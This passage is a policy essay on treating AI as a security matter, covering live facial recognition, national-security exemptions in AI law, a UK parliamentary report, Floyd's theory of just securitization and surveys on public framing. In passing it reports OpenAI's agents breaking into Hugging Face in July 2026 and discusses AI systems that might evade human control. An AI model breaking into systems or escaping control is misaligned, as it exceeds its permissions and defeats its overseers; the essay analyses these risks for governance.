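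A commander might add that the actual choice is between a flawed machine and a tired analyst. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This is a reason to be careful with average error rates, but the comparison still matters if the analyst would have killed more civilians.

Their history is also a little generous to the nuclear industry. Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, a conflict of interest much like the one they criticize in AI.

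It is also hard to show that the change in vocabulary lowered any military standard. The critics' closest example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models. When it ended, the Pentagon set up a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This shows that the Pentagon was in a hurry, but it might have been in a hurry even if AI companies had never used the words "safety case".

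### Surveillance, policing and intelligence

Civil liberties groups worry about what police and intelligence agencies do to the public in the name of security. Their main British example is live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, leads a campaign against it and has appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

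Even when facial recognition software is rarely wrong, most of the people it flags may be false matches. In a hypothetical example, police scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. The software finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Officers would get 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If they stopped everyone flagged, about 85% of those people would not be on the watchlist, though the software was right about 99.9% of the people it scanned. If it made more mistakes with black faces than with white ones, the false stops would fall disproportionately on black people.

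PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in policing, told the committee's inquiry that nobody had published a comparison of live facial recognition with less intrusive methods, or a study of its costs and benefits. Its researchers wanted independent evaluation and an open decision about which uses should be legal. In its harsher *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025), Privacy International said that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in Britain with "this level of abandon". It blamed governments for missing chances over nearly a decade to give AI tools a proper legal basis.

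The new vocabulary did not cause any of this. South Wales Police was using facial recognition six years before Britain had an AI institute under any name, and the institute does not run cameras. The objection is stronger as a warning about exemptions, since AI laws often exempt the agencies with the greatest power to intrude.

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Police generally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority to use these exceptions. But the Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so an intelligence service using live facial recognition in public solely for national security would not need permission under the Act. The exemption applies to any type of organisation,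 so it can cover private contractors. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed it during the negotiations because governments could use it as a loophole.

Defenders of the exemption argue that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, which limited what the Act's drafters could do. They also point out that the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, so a system that the police also use has to comply. National laws and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to exempt systems.

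The legal argument is weaker than it sounds. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case Privacy International had brought against Britain that a government cannot escape EU law just by saying that a measure protects national security. The case was about phone companies that had to hand over customers' data in bulk. The ruling left intelligence agencies' own activities largely alone, but it suggests that legislators could have kept some duties on the companies that sell them AI. The practical argument depends on someone checking that a system really is for national security only, and the agency that uses the system has a strong incentive to keep its uses secret.

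The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights contains the same exemption, so governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. As with American export controls, legislators granted the exemption in advance.

In the United States, critics such as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center object to having an intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's earlier job leading the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civilian regulator, partly answers this objection.

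Access to AI models is probably a bigger concern than the Force. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance, the phrase "any lawful purpose" would have allowed a great deal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, the number of analysts limited what an agency could do with millions of such records, but a model that can process them all removes that limit without any change in the law.

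The American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in 2024 for records of how it uses AI. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review new commercial models. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that reviewing a model is very different from reading its customers' conversations. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by barring the NSA, in the bill, from reading those conversations as part of its reviews.

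### Secrecy and accountability

People who lose a job or a benefit because of software can challenge the decision only if they know that software played a part. Security secrecy makes this harder to find out, but commercial secrecy has much the same effect. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military AI combines the two, since the developer hides how the model works and the armed forces hide how they use it.

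In a report published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know when AI affects them and may be unable to get a remedy when it harms them. It concluded that British law was not fit for purpose, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The law applies to AI mostly when it is put to use, so the burden falls largely on the employer or council that bought the system rather than on its designer. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop the release. The committee's press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that the risks are particularly acute for minority groups.

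The committee wanted a new AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and an independent regulator that could:

- test AI systems and approve high-risk uses in advance;
- stop a launch or order a system's withdrawal from the market;
- publish binding codes of practice and punish companies that ignore them;
- order remedies for individuals who could not afford to go to court.

It also recommended putting the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and requiring developers of powerful models to submit them for testing. It said that having a "human in the loop" for automated decisions was not enough by itself, since a person who approves everything is not supervising.

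Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) had made a similar complaint in August about the government's own purchases. The group wanted transparent procurement decisions, and accused ministers of meeting technology companies while avoiding the harder conversation about what public services should require before adopting AI.

A government spokesperson responded to the committee's report by saying that Britain had the best-resourced security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This is a poor answer to a report on discrimination, privacy and remedies, because Kyle had told the institute not to work on bias and it has no power to help individuals.

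Narayan had given a better reply to the proposal for statutory powers. He told the committee in February that the institute's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally", so he saw no need to change its design. A month earlier, the government had told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). But the institute lost access for 17 days in September, reportedly at the White House's request, which showed that the voluntary system worked only until another government objected. A British law might not have prevented this, because American companies would have faced conflicting demands, but it would have given them a reason to resist.

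Other objections concern the regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single body might lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and that a new Act would take too long to deal with the immediate risks. Existing regulators could keep their expertise if the new body mainly filled gaps, such as recruitment. In TRT Haber's Turkish report *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, argued against further delay, saying that a wait-and-see approach to such a fast-moving industry would only make the government late to notice the growing risks.

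The government was due to reply formally by 14 November. Andy Burnham's announcements at the end of that month included no new powers over companies.

### Common ground with misalignment researchers

People who work on bias and people who work on misalignment have often competed for attention. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the committee that "we get a little distracted" by the prospect of artificial general intelligence, and that the important thing is that existing systems can already pass as human. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and think that talk of existential risk has helped companies avoid ordinary standards.

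They also disagree about whom to trust with testing. Khlaaf wants evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships", while the British institute's main fund for alignment research took money from OpenAI. Many alignment researchers would accept such money, since their field is small and the companies have the models. Those who worry most about catastrophe may also accept secret reviews by an agency such as the NSA, whereas a civil liberties lawyer would ask who oversees that agency.

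Yet the committee's inquiry brought the two groups together. It heard from Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to make AI safe by design. Alton (2025) recounts in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that the committee's chair at the time quoted warnings about existential threats from Stephen Hawking and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee's report covers misalignment and the OpenAI incident as well as bias. The committee also recommended a ban on developing very powerful systems that might evade human control.

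Its proposals would help the two groups unequally.

| Proposal | For bias, privacy and fair treatment | For misalignment and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must submit powerful models to the AI Security Institute | Little help while bias stays outside its remit | Testers no longer depend on companies' goodwill |
| People must be told when AI significantly affects them | They can challenge decisions | Almost no effect |
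| High-risk systems need approval in advance | A regulator can stop a biased system before anyone uses it | Helps if the regulator counts loss of control as a risk to human rights |
| Ban on very powerful AI that may evade control | Almost no effect | Stops the most dangerous systems, if regulators can identify them in time |

Researchers who fear a catastrophe and critics who dislike the word "catastrophe" applied similar standards to AI companies, and the companies did badly by both. Both groups object to companies judging their own products. Khlaaf and Myers West make this objection about military AI. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' safety frameworks against criteria from older industries and gave them low marks, which supports the same objection.

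They could still disagree about a bill. The committee's cheapest proposal is probably to give the existing institute legal powers, because it already has the staff and the money. If ministers did only that, testers would have more power over models that might escape control, but Birtwistle's complaint of February 2025 would remain unanswered.

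## When is it right to treat AI as a security matter?

Giving the AI Security Institute legal powers would be an ordinary reform, which Parliament could debate, amend and later repeal. Officials who appeal to security often want more than ordinary reform. Wæver explained why people should be wary of these officials but didn't say when they might be right, a question that Rita Floyd, who teaches security studies at the University of Birmingham, has tried to answer.

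In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd sums up the theory of just securitization from her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*. Elsewhere she counts modest changes of behaviour as securitization, but this theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they involve. She modelled it on the just war tradition, the centuries-old debate over when a war may begin and how soldiers may fight it.

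### Floyd's conditions

Securitizing an issue is permissible, in her view, only if five conditions hold:

1. Just reason: there is an objective existential threat. This means a danger that is likely enough to threaten the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a non-human species or individual people.
2. Just referent: the thing under threat deserves protection. Morally innocent people do, because human beings are valuable in themselves. A state does only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs and respects the needs of outsiders.
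3. Right intention: those who invoke security sincerely mean to protect the thing they named.
4. Proportionality: the expected good is greater than the expected harm, and the only good that counts is the one named in the just cause.
5. Chance of success: securitization is more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

The people who carry out securitization must meet three further conditions. They must aim only at the threat that justified it. They must choose effective measures that do the least harm overall, and that harm what they are protecting less than abandoning securitization would. They must also respect a limited set of human rights.

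In *Just Initiation of Securitization* (2019), Floyd uses "basic needs" to mean chiefly physical health and autonomy. The threat to them does not have to come from an enemy. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she describes the response to Covid-19 as a full securitization of a danger that nobody intended. An AI system that causes a catastrophe nobody wanted could therefore meet the first condition.

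Officials may securitize an issue when all five conditions are met, but they are not obliged to. In *When is securitization morally required*, securitization becomes a duty only when it is the last resort. Floyd deliberately set a high standard, and she accepts that no real case may ever have met it.

### Objections to the theory

Ian Loader, a criminologist, doubts that officials would use such a theory. In a crisis they feel they have no time for ethics, and they often deny that they are securitizing anything. Floyd replies that there is usually some time. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with Covid symptoms stay at home and the legal lockdown. Recent decisions about AI support both views. American officials had about two months between Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos and the executive order of June 2026, but they stopped Fable within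 days of its release.

Paul Roe, a security scholar, objects that Floyd looks at how harmful a measure is, whereas Wæver was mainly worried about how leaders decide on it. The two can differ, because a parliament can debate for months and still pass a cruel law. Roe also thinks that security often means managing a danger without attacking its source, as when homeowners respond to burglaries by fitting alarms. Floyd answers that a harmful law without a claim of threat is not a securitization, but she concedes that milder security measures need their own principles, which would give more weight to public consent. Most AI measures so far are of this milder kind, and her five conditions do not include consent.

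The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale applied the theory to white supremacy in the United States. She argued that courts, police and hospitals can together threaten African Americans' basic needs even when many of their staff intend no harm. If she is right, structural risks from AI could also count as existential threats. But she worried that the fifth condition would rule out resistance by weak groups. Floyd said this was a misreading because the condition is comparative. A measure that is unlikely to work can still pass if every milder alternative is even less likely to work.

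### Three measures judged by the conditions

Suppose a government requires AI companies to protect the weights of their best models to at least RAND's third security level, which should stop criminal gangs and industrial spies. Most of this needs no special justification, since governments already require banks and hospitals to guard money and records. Floyd's conditions start to matter if officials go further, for example by secretly monitoring employees or barring foreign researchers from the laboratories where they work.

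Those harsher steps are weakest on the criterion of just reason. A thief who copied one of today's models could do serious damage with it, but nobody has shown that this would threaten a country's survival. Evidence that a stolen model would let a small group kill large numbers of people would change this judgment. But if an equally capable model were free to download, even the ordinary rule would achieve little.

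Mandatory review by the National Security Agency, as in the American AI Security Act, is a harder case. Again, the compulsion isn't unusual, but the secrecy is. Supporters can hardly prove an existential threat in advance, because the point of a review is to find out whether there is one. The proposal is weaker still on the fifth condition, since a civilian body with cleared staff might carry out the reviews with less harm, as the example of Britain's institute suggests.

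The case for having the NSA test AI models depends partly on whether civilian testers can get the secret knowledge needed to test for weapons risks. The case would be much stronger if the agencies could not safely share that knowledge, and also stronger if Congress refused to fund an alternative. The Commerce Department's testing centre is so small that the NSA may be the only American body that could start soon.

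The case for a secret state project to build superintelligence, of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted, is weakest on proportionality. Its supporters can count only the benefit they gave as the reason for the project, such as preventing a Chinese victory, and not cured diseases or economic growth. They must weigh that benefit against the added risks of war, of losing control of the system, and of a few officials holding enormous power.

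In a hypothetical case, the project cuts the chance of a hostile victory from 10% to 4%, but the hurry raises the chance of losing control of the AI system from 1% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the project raises the total risk by one percentage point and fails this condition. A reliable way to control the system might hold the second risk to 3%, and the project would then pass. Justifying it would still require proof that the rival was close and that no agreement could stop both sides.

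The project also has trouble meeting other conditions. A government that claims to protect its people but mostly wants dominance has the wrong intention. Floyd also requires a state to respect the needs of outsiders, and the people of Brazil or Kenya would share the risk of losing control of AI without any say in the project.

### What security language won in 2025 and 2026

The best case for security language is practical. Officials who thought of safety as red tape or censorship were often unmoved by safety arguments, but they already have budgets, staff and laws for security. Someone who thinks alignment research is urgent might reasonably accept an institute with "security" in its name if that keeps the institute well funded.

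Some evidence supports the claim that security language reaches people whom safety arguments don't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In early 2025 JD Vance dismissed talk of AI safety, and sixteen months later Trump signed an order for classified tests of frontier models. But Anthropic's Mythos came in between, and its capabilities probably mattered more than the security language.

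The two countries differ on funding. Britain's fund for alignment research grew under the institute's new name. In the United States, security language brought in plenty of money, but mostly for buying AI. A single Pentagon AI contract could be worth twenty times the testing centre's annual budget.

The British institute got early access to Mythos but lost access to new models for part of September 2026, reportedly at the White House's request. An institute that relies on national security to gain access has little basis to object when a larger ally cites its own national security to block it.

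The weakest claim is that security measures survive a change of government. President Biden's reporting duty rested on a defence law, but Trump ended it anyway. The British institute survived the switch from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, while it still had "safety" in its name. CAISI did outlast the change of president, though with less freedom to publish.

Security language also creates problems for people who want regulation. The AI Now Institute finds that companies and national security officials increasingly cite the race with China to resist regulation of large technology firms, including on competition and data privacy. An advocate who wins a budget by citing that race may later find opponents using the same argument against a safety law.

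### Does the framing persuade the public?

A good test would show randomly chosen groups a national-security message, a safety message or a race message, and then compare their support for AI rules. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest is a 2019 American study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

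- a security official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could bring a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It lowered support for more military AI spending by 27%. The call to stay ahead did little, perhaps because respondents had already read about the race. Respondents didn't see cooperation with China and military investment as opposites, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more investment. The sample was 2,000 (GovAI, *Appendix C*). The study is useful for understanding views on rivalry, but it did not measure support for regulation, and most people then knew much less about AI.

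In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while those about existential risk came last. The test ranked messages by how likely they were to make people act, so it does not show how much any of them changes support for a law. Some of the researchers work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public on AI.

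*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 59% in favour of federal national-security testing. Republicans supported national-security testing more than Democrats did (65% to 56%), but even more Republicans, 72%, supported safety testing. The two questions described separate proposals, so the gap may not be due to the wording. Still, it is some evidence against the view that conservatives need to hear the word "security" to support AI testing. As expected, more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%).

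A real incident may persuade people better than any label. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members recorded their reactions while listening to a script. In July, warnings from AI company chiefs were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. By August the researchers had replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the effect was "sizable". The summary omits the number of participants, and the script had also changed in other ways. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, but most of the conservative men who feared that rules would bind only America wanted a binding international agreement.

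A much smaller experiment points the same way on cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 participants in which a story about a national conflict over AI raised the estimated chance of a mutual pause by the United States and China from 13% to 19%. With so few participants, the result does little more than justify a larger study.

Many people accept that there is a race without wanting fewer rules:

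- 43% of Americans call it extremely or very important that their country leads in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).
- In a Gallup survey, Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would put speed first.
- Voters made the same choice when the question mentioned losing America's lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026).

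The public also seems to want international rules for military AI, where one might expect national feeling to be strongest. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in seven countries chose between packages of rules. They preferred international rules to national ones, and this preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

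So security language does not seem necessary to win public support for AI rules. It could still matter inside governments, where a few officials control the budget, but these surveys did not cover those officials.

### Regulating AI like medicines and aircraft

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the evidence, and an airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. These powers are stronger than anything in Trump's 2026 order, yet neither industry is in a state of emergency. The rules are public, the regulator has to explain its decisions, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. Congress tightened US drug law in 1962 in response to a disaster rather than an enemy, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad.

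Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour this approach because some AI risks will never disappear, and an emergency is a poor basis for managing them permanently. Managing risk also leaves room to consider social and economic harms that a threat framing would push aside. They repeat Wæver's warning that states may use securitization to expand their power without good reason. The Pentagon's supply-chain risk label for Anthropic is a recent example.

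Ordinary regulation can stop a dangerous product quickly, despite the objection that it is too slow for software that changes every few months. Approval is often slow, but in March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, using ordinary powers and giving their reasons in public. A law giving officials similar powers over AI could have let them suspend Fable without pretending that the problem was its foreign users.

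The Boeing 737 MAX also shows how ordinary regulation can fail. The American regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work, and the two crashes killed 346 people. AI regulators would depend on companies even more, because the companies have most of the experts. This is a reason to pay for independent testers and to set up separate accident investigators, as aviation has. Such investigators could have demanded training records from OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins of July 2026.

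Ordinary regulation also applies only within a jurisdiction. An American licence does not bind a Chinese laboratory, so treaties and protection against spies would still be necessary. If ordinary politics were tried and failed against a proven existential threat, securitization would become a duty under Floyd's theory, rather than only being permitted. Legislators can prepare for that by deciding now who may order a shutdown, on what evidence and for how long.

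### What desecuritizing AI would involve

Floyd also sets conditions for ending a securitization. Officials must end a justified one when the threat is gone and an unjustified one immediately. They should announce the end publicly, drop both the security language and the security measures, and repair the damage so that the emergency does not return.

The first of these is awkward for AI, because nobody will ever be able to announce that hackers have stopped using it. Governments would have to judge each measure separately. Companies would go on guarding their weights and testers would go on looking for weapons knowledge. In the United States the changes might be:

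- publishing the rules that decide which models need review, while keeping the test questions secret;
- letting the Commerce Department's testing centre publish its evaluations again;
- sending reports of AI incidents to a civilian agency under rules that the Pentagon does not write;
- replacing the improvised use of export controls with a law that requires reasons and allows appeals.

Repair might begin with telling Anthropic why the government restricted its models in June, and withdrawing the supply-chain label.

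Some of the measures of 2025 and 2026 would be easy to reverse, as the short-lived export controls on Anthropic showed. Routines are harder to reverse, because once an agency has a classified testing programme, the cleared staff and contractors who depend on it have a reason to keep it going. The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act would also be hard to remove, because governments that benefit from it would have to agree.

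Counterterrorism is a discouraging precedent for ending security measures. Fiona de Londras, a legal scholar, describes how the UN Security Council responded to the September 2001 attacks by requiring states to make permanent changes to their laws. The UN also set up bodies with fixed terms, but it has always renewed them. An expiry date is therefore not enough unless someone has to argue for renewal and might lose. De Londras doubts that anyone can now undo the system. Floyd thinks it would be difficult but possible, and suggests moving the agencies' attention to another real threat. AI would be an obvious candidate, but choosing it would only move the problem to AI.

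A secret superintelligence project would be the hardest to undo. Closing it would not delete the weights or erase what the researchers had learned, and rivals who had started their own projects could not verify that it had closed. When the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, some Soviet officials assumed that it had kept a hidden programme.
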